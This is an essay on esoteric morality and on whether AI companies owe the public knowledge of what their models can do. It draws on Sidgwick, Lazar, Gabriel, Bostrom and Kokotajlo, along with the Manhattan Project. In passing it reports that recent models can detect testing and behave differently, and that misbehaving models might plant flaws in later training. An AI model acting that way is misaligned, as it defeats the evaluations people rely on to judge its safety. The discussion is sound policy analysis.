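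De Lazari-Radek and Singer think Hooker can't rule out esoteric morality as firmly as he does, because his own theory includes a rule that people must prevent disasters, and sometimes only secrecy will do that. But Hooker could accept this and still insist on publicity. "You may deceive people if nothing else will prevent a disaster" is a rule that parents could teach and voters could debate. It permits secret acts without being secret itself, like the rule that lets police search a warehouse without warning.

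They therefore disagree only about cases where knowledge of the *rule* would do serious harm. There may be few such cases because, as Hooker notes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for openness about ethics in most circumstances.

### What only the people affected can know

The philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks most of the usual objections to esoteric morality fail. In his view, it is coherent because a statement can be true even if some people shouldn't believe it. It also doesn't have to involve unfair blame, since a consequentialist can decline to blame people for breaking rules they were never told about.

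Cholbi's own objection is that the people who carry a moral theory's burdens should have a say, simply because the theorist would otherwise lack important evidence. Every moral theory requires people to accept some burdens in return for benefits. To know whether a burden is reasonable, we need to know how heavy it is, and the people who carry it usually know that best. Someone who has never been a parent, or seen a friend die in battle, can't fully understand the experience from other people's descriptions. The people who carry a burden can still be mistaken about whether it is reasonable. Dickens's Scrooge thinks ordinary morality requires too much of him, but we have good reasons to disagree.

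Suppose a health ministry secretly decides that rural patients matter less than urban ones because they cost more to treat. It closes a rural dialysis unit and sends its patients forty miles away three times a week. The patients know how the drive home feels after four hours of dialysis, which the ministry can't learn from the distance alone.

The ministry could ask them about the drive without revealing its principle. Cholbi recognises this difficulty and answers that the parts of a moral theory support one another. If people find a burden unreasonable, we have to decide which part of the theory to change, so he concludes that the whole theory must be open to their scrutiny.

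This last step goes rather far, since patients can be experts on dialysis without being experts on moral theory. But his narrower point still raises a problem for secret policies. The ministry could learn from its survey how hard the journey is, but not whether the patients could accept that burden *for the ministry's reason*, because it never told them the reason.

### Would secrecy end if everyone were a utilitarian?

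Sidgwick regarded secret morality as a regrettable feature of existing societies. He thought the paradoxes would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, because everyone would know that everyone else reasoned the same way. Adrian Piper (1978) argues in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* that they would remain even there.

Piper builds on an argument by the legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson. Suppose two utilitarians have promised to play tennis, and each will do whatever produces the most happiness. Ann should go to the court only if Ben will be there, and Ben will be there only if he expects Ann. He can expect her only if going is the best thing for her to do, which in turn depends on whether he expects her. Their promise doesn't settle the matter, because a utilitarian doesn't keep promises for their own sake. Neither has a reason to expect the other to come or to stay away,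 and Piper concludes that openly acknowledged utilitarianism would make promises, and even truthful statements, useless.

Several philosophers tried to answer Hodgson. Singer argued in 1972 that utilitarians would usually tell the truth because they would lack the selfish and malicious motives that make people lie. Allan Gibbard suggested that utilitarians would keep some early agreements to teach one another what to expect. Piper replies that benevolence can also be a motive for lying, and that the teaching Gibbard describes could never begin, because people learn nothing from a kept promise until they already rely on promises.

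Piper's argument seems to prove too much. Suppose a game adds 10 units of happiness and a wasted trip subtracts 5. If Ben goes with probability *p*, the expected value is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) if Ann goes and −5*p* if she stays home, since she also cares about Ben's wasted trip. Going is better whenever *p* is more than one in four. The agreement only has to convince each player that the chance of the other going is above that level, and after that their expectations support each other. It can do this quite easily, because both want the game and neither has any reason to mislead the other.

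Piper's argument is much stronger when benevolence does give someone a reason to mislead. Suppose Ann advises Ben to take a job in another city. If Ben knows that she is a strict utilitarian, he has to wonder whether she really wants him to take it, or expects him to refuse and do something else she prefers. He can't settle this by asking her. Piper concludes that a utilitarian has to hide her convictions even from close friends, and so ends up living like the only adult in a community of children.

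Parents also hide things from their children, but they can explain what they did once the children grow up. Piper thinks a utilitarian can never expect to do the same, because openness would fail even among perfect utilitarians. If the tennis example shows that ideal utilitarians could coordinate, her claim that secrecy must be permanent is too strong. But people who justify deception as temporary should still be able to say what would end it.

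### Whether leaders know better

Luban places the dispute in a longer history in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), a chapter in a book edited by Robert Goodin. Plato and Machiavelli thought governments need to lie. Kant and other Enlightenment writers believed ordinary citizens could think about politics without a guardian. Luban calls this belief the Enlightenment's "article of faith". It is easy to doubt because most of us know very little about most public policies.

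Luban replies that the public's ignorance isn't enough to justify secrecy. Leaders must also know better, so defenders of secrecy have to explain why the people who become leaders would have better judgment. It isn't obvious that they would. Elections select people who can win votes, and companies tend to promote people who can make money or run large projects. Some of these people have excellent judgment, but they weren't chosen for their skill at deciding when to deceive the public.

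Leaders must also know better than others about the specific question being decided. A civil engineer knows more than a farmer about whether a dam is likely to fail, but not about whether the farmer would rather move or take the risk. Sidgwick's phrase "enlightened few" makes this easy to miss because it describes people by their wisdom, without specifying whether they hold office.

Even if officials do judge better in secret, that may not justify secrecy, because secret mistakes tend to last longer. Suppose officials judge correctly in 70 of 100 cases when they act in secret, but in only 60 when they face public debate. If people discover and correct open mistakes after one year, while secret ones last five, openness causes 40 years of bad policy and secrecy causes 150. These numbers are invented, and some decisions can't be corrected at all, but a defender of secrecy has to compare how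 long mistakes last as well as how often they happen.

A consequentialist can accept this whole argument because it is about results. The argument would still allow secrecy where leaders have a clear advantage and someone can discover their mistakes.

### From a right act to the authority to do it

A secret act can have the best results even if nobody has the authority to do it, just as the stranger who moved a parked car before a flood had no right to touch it. In de Lazari-Radek and Singer's example, the army's rules require life imprisonment for desertion, without exception. The general may have done the right thing for the soldier's children, but he had no power to waive the penalty.

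On Sidgwick's view, an act can be right without giving anyone else a duty to put up with it. He thought that A may act rightly while B, C and D rightly condemn A, and that governments should resist even some justified revolts. Acting rightly is therefore different from having legitimate authority, because people with legitimate authority can usually expect others not to obstruct them.

The gap matters less when people only try to persuade others. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, consider the view that no single person's emissions make a morally significant difference to climate change. If many people believe it, few will cut their emissions. Voiron and Puumala therefore suggest that consequentialists should promote "faux principles", such as a duty to minimise one's emissions whether or not it makes a difference. This may be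 dishonest, but listeners can still argue or ignore the advice. A government that fined people for their emissions on grounds it privately thought false would be using force, so it would need authority as well as good intentions.

Eggleston comes close to this issue when he discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your affairs without being forced to respect your interests, even if, like a kindly master, they never harm you. Eggleston argues that Pettit's theory might permit esoteric morality, because secrecy might sometimes serve people's common interests. But a kindly master also serves people's interests, and still dominates them because nothing forces him to do so. Secrecy usually makes it harder to force the powerful to respect people's interests. Eggleston has a better argument when he points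 out that Pettit wants to reduce the total amount of domination, which could occasionally mean accepting some.

The best consequentialist answer is to judge authority by its results as well. We can ask which system for making such decisions would do the most good over many years, rather than whether one secret act would. This system might well allow some secrets, since complete openness can be dangerous, but it would have to limit who may keep them and have someone check them. An official who kept a secret within those limits would have authority from the system, even if that secret turned out to be a mistake.

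This answer is good, but it gives up much of what Sidgwick defended. It allows secret acts without requiring a secret system, and people can object to a badly designed system only if they know how it works. Some consequentialists might prefer a system that the public misunderstands, in which officials appear to follow strict rules but secretly use their own judgment. That would bring back Luban's problem about who those officials are. It would also make their power depend on a false belief. Deceiving the public might secure its cooperation, but it wouldn't give officials a right to that power.

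A tougher-minded consequentialist could say that authority doesn't matter in itself, and that an official without it should still act in secret whenever doing so has the best results. This view is consistent, but an official who holds it can't claim that other people ought to accept the decision, and has no grounds to complain if a court punishes them for it. The same is true of an AI company that hides what its model can do because it expects disclosure to cause harm.

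## Whether AI companies owe knowledge to the people who bear the risks

Kant and Rawls wrote mainly about states and their laws, but private companies hold most of the knowledge about the most capable AI systems. A company can fairly point out that ordinary firms keep their plans private. A bakery that opens a second shop may ruin a nearby rival, but it doesn't owe that rival a warning.

The three main arguments that an AI company owes more than the bakery does are that it exercises power over people, that it belongs to the basic institutions of their society, and that it imposes risks on them that they never agreed to bear.

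### Power over other people

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes the argument from power. Lazar, a philosopher, defines power as one-way control: you can shape my prospects, options or beliefs, and I can't do the same to you. Even if you use this power well, it leaves me exposed to your mistakes and makes us unequal. Good aims are therefore not enough. You must also exercise the power by proper procedures, which Lazar calls legitimacy, and have the right to hold it, which he calls authority. From there the argument runs as follows:

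1. When the stakes are high, people may govern others only if they follow proper procedures and the governed have authorised them.
2. Nobody can enforce procedures they can't see, and authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting without knowing to what.
3. The governed must therefore be able to find out whether both conditions hold.
4. They can do so only if those who govern can explain how they decide and who gave them the right to.

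Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that secretly picks 100 residents to be litter constables, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. You can't tell this constable from any other stranger giving orders. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

The explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen see what rules the company applies, what evidence it relies on, and who is responsible. It doesn't have to cover the inner workings of a model or every decision. The company owes it mainly to the whole political community, not just to the people a decision harms. When publishing an explanation would let people cheat the system, Lazar would let the company give it to the public's representatives instead.

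An AI company may have power over people without governing them. Governing, in Lazar's sense, means settling and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A social media company does this when it decides which posts to remove. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that developers of leading models do something similar when they write the rules for what those models will discuss. But a company that secretly uses a model good at finding software flaws sets no rules for a hospital or its patients. It can still change their prospects, as an employer can by closing the only factory in town.

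Lazar accepts that his conclusion is conditional: if AI systems govern people, their owners owe explanations. A company does not seem to govern people merely because its best model is designing the next one, even if that work settles how everybody will live. James Watt's steam engine changed how millions of people lived, but Watt did not govern them. So Lazar's argument is strong for systems that already decide what people may see, say or receive, and weaker for a model used only inside the company that built it.

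### Part of society's basic institutions

Rawls applied his principles to a society's main institutions. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI is becoming part of them. Courts use risk scores in bail decisions, welfare agencies use software to decide who qualifies for support, and banks use it to approve loans. Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks these systems meet both of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice, because they deeply affect people's life chances and influence whether inequality builds up until the poorest must accept whatever terms the rich offer.

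If so, Rawls's publicity condition applies to them. Whoever deploys such a system needs a public reason for using it, and business advantage doesn't count as one. Gabriel also derives a duty to test systems before deployment and to explain in nontechnical language how they perform. Because of the duty to test, a company can't avoid disclosing a danger by never checking for it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) points out that disclosure could largely solve the problem of secrecy around a simple sentencing tool, because any statistician could then check it. But recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even complete access may not reveal what they would do elsewhere. A company testing such a model should at least disclose how much it trusts the results.

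Gabriel's examples are all systems used by courts, agencies and banks, so they don't include a model that a company keeps to itself. His broader argument, which draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, does cover such a model. Winner held that when a technology's impact is great enough, citizens should have a chance to influence decisions about it, whatever institution it belongs to. Otherwise, private actors would control too much of the future.

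The natural objection is that requiring public justification would crowd out private research. Gabriel replies that freedom doesn't necessarily grow when fewer people have to justify themselves, since it also depends on regulating practices that could interfere with other people's freedom. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Researchers often can't say in advance what an experiment is for, and if they had to defend each one in public, they would probably attempt fewer unusual ones.

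A company has a stronger claim to freedom of research when it is studying a model than when it is relying on one. Engineers who test a new model for dangers on an isolated computer are doing research. Once they let the model write the company's software or train its successor, they are using it and can hardly claim a scientist's freedom from interference. A duty to inform the public could reasonably begin at that point.

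### Risks that people have not agreed to bear

Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, describe companies' internal and often private AI development as a threat to society. If they are right, putting people in danger may be enough to make a company owe them knowledge, whether or not it governs anyone or counts as a basic institution.

The argument starts from the premise that exposing someone to a serious risk needs a justification, even if no harm follows. A man who fires a rifle across a crowded beach has wronged the bathers even if he misses them all. Imposing a serious risk is usually acceptable either because people consent to it or because it is part of a fair arrangement that benefits them too. But people can't consent to a risk they have never heard of, and they can't tell whether it is fair. So whoever imposes the risk owes them knowledge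 of it.

The familiar model is informed consent in medicine. A surgeon explains what an operation is for, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are, and the patient may refuse. This can't work for activities that put millions of people at risk, such as driving or running a railway, because a single refusal would stop the activity for everybody.

We accept the risks of driving because most of us impose roughly the same risk on one another and we all benefit from having roads. The patients at the hospital impose no comparable risk on the AI company. They might benefit if the hidden model helps discover a medicine, but they can't weigh that benefit against the danger if they don't know about either.

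People who can't veto a decision can still use knowledge of its risks to protect themselves, to object while the decision can still change, and to claim compensation afterwards. For this they need to know what the danger is, roughly how serious it is, whom it threatens and what the company is doing about it, but not how the model was trained. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold methods but a poor reason to withhold a danger, just as a brewery may keep its recipe secret but not the fact that its boiler could explode. Rivals may learn something from hearing that a capability exists, but firms aren't normally allowed to avoid a commercial loss by keeping other people in danger.

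Trucking firms endanger strangers without sending them reports, but everyone already knows that trucks are dangerous, so pedestrians can look before crossing and voters can demand a lower speed limit. An AI company therefore can't cite trucking to show that it is being singled out unfairly.

It is harder to decide how large a risk must be before the company owes anyone an explanation. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will cause an accident that injures one million people in a country of 300 million. Each person's own risk is about 1 in 3 million, which hardly anyone would change their plans to avoid. But the expected number of injuries is 100, and a company that expected its factory to injure 100 people would have to answer for it. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones with much confidence. But the example shows that people may have a strong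 claim to debate a danger together even when each has little reason to take precautions alone.

### The legal duty to warn

Product law already recognises a duty of this kind. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to warn people about foreseeable dangers that aren't obvious, if a reasonable warning would reduce them. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law extends this duty beyond the sale in some cases. A seller should warn people if it knows, or ought to know, of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. This applies only if the seller can identify and reach the people in danger, and they are probably unaware of the risk and could act on a warning.

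The hospital example seems to meet all these conditions. The company knows what the model can do, hospitals are easy to find, and their managers could patch their software. But the duty falls on sellers, and the company hasn't sold the model. It might therefore have to warn customers about the weaker version it releases in the autumn, but not have to warn anyone about the stronger one it has used since March.

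The law on chemical plants is a closer precedent. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that makes plants tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they store, and residents can ask to see the reports. A plant can claim the exact identity of a chemical as a trade secret, but it must still describe the general type and identify the chemical to a doctor who needs to know in order to treat a patient. Residents are entitled to this information because they live near the plant, whether or not they buy anything from it.

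### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company also warned that misbehaving models could plant flaws in its systems or in the training of later models, and that it might become less able to measure such problems.

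Anyone can read the prospectus, so Anthropic wasn't hiding this from everyone else, and it had published similar facts before. In June, *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written over 80% of the company's code in May. By September the share was above 90%, according to *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (TecStudio, 2026).

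Investors can demand more information from a company than the public can. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose all material information, and investors can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement or omits something important. Someone who isn't an investor, such as a hospital patient, can read the same prospectus but can't sue over what it omits. Laws on AI disclosure have begun to narrow this gap, but they don't give the public a comparable right to sue.

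Investors also need different facts from the people who bear the risks. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Suppose a company has a hidden model that could break into hospital networks, but the company would lose no customers and pay no damages if the model did so. Hospitals would need to know this even though investors could ignore it. The same disclosure can also matter to each group for different reasons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which threatens the value of shareholders' shares and means that there may be no one able to compensate an injured patient.

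The patients' lack of dealings with the company seems to strengthen their claim to information, because they can't decline to be exposed to the risks, whereas an investor who dislikes the risks can decline to buy the shares. So the difference seems hard to defend on the grounds that investors get information in return for their money.

Under a comparable duty to people at risk, a company would have to disclose any fact that could reasonably affect how they protect themselves or what they ask of the company and their government. The duty would apply from the start of internal use, and someone would be liable for false statements or omissions. But copying securities law too closely would be a mistake, because companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to list every conceivable danger. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800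 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A hospital manager who received 70,000 words of warnings would not know which flaw to patch.

### Which public

An AI company could owe knowledge to its users, to the citizens of its own country, or to everyone its models put at risk. Users are too narrow a group, since people at risk, such as a hospital's patients, may never have used the company's products. Lazar argues that users' agreement to the terms of service can't bind the other people it affects, and that it means little as acceptance of the risks when refusing would cut someone off from the digital world.

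Lazar's and Gabriel's main arguments support a duty to citizens. In Lazar's view, an army that uses AI owes an explanation to the representatives of the people it protects but not to the enemy. That limit is sensible for an army, but people abroad are not a Californian AI company's enemies. If the company's duty comes from imposing a risk, a hospital in Lagos exposed to that risk has as good a claim to an explanation as one in Los Angeles.

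The argument from risk fits what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is appealing when one country dams a river and a country downstream loses its water. But it is hard to apply because the people affected depend on the decision, so we would need to know the result before we could settle who should have a say. For example, training a dangerous model affects the people it might harm, while cancelling it affects patients who would have benefited from discoveries made with it.

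The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle should cover everyone a decision might affect, and accepted that this would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. A global risk affects everyone, so the vote can't be limited to a smaller group, and there is no assembly in which eight billion people could decide.

These problems are much less serious for knowledge than for votes. Each extra voter makes your vote count for less, but a warning is no less useful to you because other people read it too. A company can also publish a warning without first working out who is affected. But it can't tell every hospital in the world about a danger without also telling criminals and hostile governments.

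A reasonable compromise is for the company to tell everyone about the danger and the rule for withholding details, and to give the details in confidence to those who must act on them, wherever they live. The company would also owe its own country's citizens or their representatives an account of who made the decision, because they can change the law that governs it. People abroad would still know about a danger they had little power to reduce, though they could press their own governments to act.

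### What people want companies to disclose

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of the American adults surveyed supported making the companies behind the most powerful AI systems "publicly disclose the results of safety testing". Support was almost the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%). The survey covered 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

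The survey probably overstates support for disclosure, because the published answers to that question include no "don't know" option. When the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many of them must also have supported disclosure, perhaps without much thought.

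The question also didn't mention any drawbacks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, shows how much support can depend on the alternatives offered. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The survey didn't ask separately about disclosure, but most of its policy questions paired each option with the best objection to it. Respondents still preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for disclosure would likely fall if people had to weigh it against helping hackers, but it could fall a long way and still be a majority.

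Neither survey asked specifically about models that companies use but haven't released, and neither included anyone outside the United States.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociologist's sense: a widespread belief among the people subject to power that its use is rightful. Polls can measure that belief directly, but they can't show whether the power really is rightful. Nine people in ten might want to see a company's payroll without having any right to, and the hospital's patients would deserve a warning even if most people preferred not to think about AI. The polls do give legislators good reason to believe that voters would support turning a moral duty to disclose into a legal one.

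## The reasons given for hiding what an AI system can do

A company that owes people a warning may still have good reason to withhold some of what it knows. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm, without trying to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He noted that a hazard to one person can benefit others. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, only the criminal has reason to regret it. So calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether anyone should hide it.

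AI companies might give four reasons for secrecy: details help people do harm, news of a breakthrough speeds up rivals, the public might react badly, and the company would lose a commercial advantage. Each reason supports hiding different information from different people for a different length of time.

### Details that help people do harm

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for the risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. If a company's model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the flaw's exact location is also hazardous data. The company should share it only with the people who can fix the flaw until hospitals have installed the repair. A pathogen's design may have to stay secret indefinitely, because a vaccine could take years and may never come. The company also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from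 theft for as long as the model is dangerous.

A warning needn't include any of this, but it can still carry some risk. An "idea hazard" comes from sharing a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared team of physicists might need little more than the idea of a fission bomb to start building one. An "attention hazard" comes from drawing attention to something people already know. Attackers have many possible targets, and a company narrows their search if it announces that its model is unusually good at attacking one brand of hospital equipment.

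The company can avoid most of this risk by wording the warning carefully. "Our model finds serious flaws in widely used software" gives hospital managers a reason to patch quickly while giving criminals little new information. Silence can also attract attention because, as Bostrom points out, people who discover that someone is concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it in the 1980s.

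METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a moderate version of this reason in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some security, and that companies needn't announce every capability immediately, just as researchers who find a software flaw wait before publishing it. But ignorance can also help wrongdoers. For example, people who don't know that a model can produce a photorealistic picture of anything have less reason to be suspicious of pictures, so they are easier to fool.

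### News that speeds up rivals

Learning that something is possible can help a rival even if the rival doesn't know how it was done. If a company reveals that its model can do most of an AI researcher's work, other companies may put more computing power into building a similar model. To prevent this, the company has to hide the capability itself from its rivals for as long as its lead lasts. Rivals read public announcements, so the company has to hide it from the public too, although it could still brief a regulator in confidence.

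The argument for keeping rivals behind comes largely from Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A company with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system much slower. And the more companies are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

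This is a strong argument for keeping code and methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding capabilities, which Bostrom treats separately. He thinks openness about capabilities might make the race worse, but would also help governments and other outsiders prepare and oversee what companies do. He favours openness about safety techniques almost without reservation, provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

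Whether hiding a capability helps also depends on what rivals already believe. News of a working atomic bomb would have surprised most physicists in 1942. But leading AI companies are already trying to automate AI research, so if they heard that one of them had made progress, the others would learn something about timing but little about what to try.

The argument also assumes that the leading company will use its lead to be careful. If it hides a model for six months and spends that time using the model to build the next one as fast as possible, the secrecy has not improved safety.

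An AI system's capabilities may also not stay secret for long. In his earlier paper, Bostrom suggested that military secrets may leak faster as a country's technological lead grows, so perhaps no country can hide more than about one generation of weapons. If AI is similar, a larger lead would be harder to keep secret.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He explains why he dropped this view in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

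He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that only an international agreement could slow them down much. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying and hacking, even if the American public doesn't.

He had also pictured openness too simply, as a choice between publishing a model's weights and telling people nothing. He now prefers a middle course, in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, outside scientists can study them, and terrorists can't get the weights. Finally, he had hoped to prevent abuses of power by making sure good people built AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse that power.

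Kokotajlo guesses that companies usually announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to try to keep AGI secret for longer, while they use it to build more powerful systems. During that time, a few dozen people might be responsible for judging whether those systems are safe. He worries most about flaws that lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them, because a single such flaw could be catastrophic. Openness might put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for them.

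Kokotajlo concedes that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident in his conclusions. The weakest conclusion is probably that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. A company can usually move computing power from its customers to its researchers, so alarming news could still speed up its research. But his case for openness holds as long as this effect is small compared with the value of outside scrutiny.

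### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

Kokotajlo compares secret AGI development to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He says the project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The historical record largely supports this, though a few members of Congress knew.

Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944 through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders told other members that the money was for the war effort and could not be questioned. When Senator Harry Truman asked about the costs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation.

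Officials also tried to satisfy curious legislators with harmless details. Congressman Engel wanted to see the project's costs before a House debate. In a memo, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) recommended showing him rough figures for things like land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Patterson also suggested that two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion might visit the main sites.

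The Soviet Union learned much more. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, says that the spies Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass enabled the Soviet success. Declassified documents revealed a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. American officials did not know how badly their secrecy had failed. Aftergood (2014) reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the project's own history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information.

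The Allies also overestimated their rival. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) explains that they feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission in 1944 found that Germany had made little progress. The fear was reasonable at first, but the work and the secrecy continued after the reason for them had gone. Bostrom recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman later felt he had failed morally by not reconsidering his part in the project at that point.

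The secrecy may still have kept details from Germany and Japan. The comparison is imperfect because an elected government ran the Manhattan Project during a war, and an AI company can't claim either justification. But the project does show that secrecy can keep information from a country's own legislators more effectively than from its adversaries. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* counts it as an overwhelming advantage that secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations".

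### Fear of the public's reaction

According to Kokotajlo, the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. An AI company might likewise fear that an angry public would shut it down. It might also fear that the news itself would hurt people, but preventing that harm requires much less secrecy.

Bad news can hurt. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has just died in a war. If the letter telling her arrives late, she will die in peace. People may also hurt one another by reacting to bad news, for example if everyone tries to withdraw their savings after hearing that an AI model can break into banks. This could justify hiding a danger from the general public for the days or weeks it takes to prepare a remedy or clear advice. Research on panic can help show how often even this short delay is necessary. But unlike the mother, who can do nothing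 about her son's death, hospital managers who hear of a danger can usually act on it.

If the company fears that people will stop the project, it has to hide the capability from the public and from any legislator or regulator who might act on the public's anger. It also has to keep the secret until the project can no longer be stopped, because a shorter delay would only postpone the opposition.

The public can be wrong. Bostrom mentions the European debate about genetically modified crops, which some people think would have gone better if scientists and officials had dominated it. A mistaken ban on a useful AI system could lead to deaths, and Sidgwick might have thought this justified secrecy. Others reply, as Bostrom also notes, that such questions are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials, who have their own interests. A company that hides a project to protect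 it from the public also dismisses people's objections before hearing them.

Secrecy may also make the eventual reaction worse. AI Frontiers notes that after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, American rules became so strict that construction of new reactors stalled until 2013. An accident with a secret AI model would probably anger people even more than an accident with one they had been able to debate.

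### Losing a commercial advantage

A company has an interest in hiding its training methods and internal tools from competitors for as long as they are worth copying. It may also refuse to sell its best model. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors a tool it could use to speed up its own research, and Stix and colleagues expect automated research to widen the leading company's lead.

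Society can benefit from some of this secrecy. Bostrom discusses a tradition in economics, going back to Joseph Schumpeter, which holds that firms invest in new ideas partly because they can profit from keeping them to themselves. If they had to share everything immediately, they might do less research. But other incentives would remain, since copying an idea takes time and many of the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

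None of this requires a company to hide what its model can do, which companies usually like to advertise. They have a commercial reason to hide a capability mainly when disclosing it would bring regulation, lawsuits or awkward questions from customers, and that reason is much the same as fear of the public.

Commercial motives are hard to detect because they often lead to the same secrecy as safety concerns do. A company can say it hides its methods to prevent a dangerous race when it mostly wants to protect its profits. One test is whether it will brief a regulator who can keep a secret. Doing so would not set it back in the race, so a company that refuses probably has another reason. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders, access to secrets is their main source of power.

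### The unilateralist's curse

People with no selfish motives can also make bad decisions about secrets. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which each member can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants what is best for everyone, but some will overestimate the benefits of publishing. Only one of them has to publish, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

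In their model, publishing has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each member's estimate is *V* plus a random error that averages zero. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking publication would do good. With *N* members, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people and 58% for five.

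The hydrogen bomb is a real example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite.

The curse can count against secrecy as well as disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it also works in reverse, when any one member can block an action. If a company's warning has a true value of +1 but needs the approval of five managers, the most pessimistic manager decides, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly veto it.

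Whether the curse counts against disclosing or concealing therefore depends on who can act alone. We should expect too many leaks if hundreds of employees know a secret and any of them could leak it, and too few warnings if every department can veto one. If one chief executive makes the decision, the curse doesn't apply, though that person could still be mistaken.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to using the model. If five companies could each start using a risky model, the one most optimistic about its safety will probably go first. Concealment makes this worse because the other four and everyone else can't object to something they don't know about.

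Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision, set themselves a higher standard for acting, or follow a majority vote. Discussion may be impossible if sharing the information is the danger, and the result of a vote depends on who takes part. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971, would presumably have voted against releasing them, while the public might well have voted for release.

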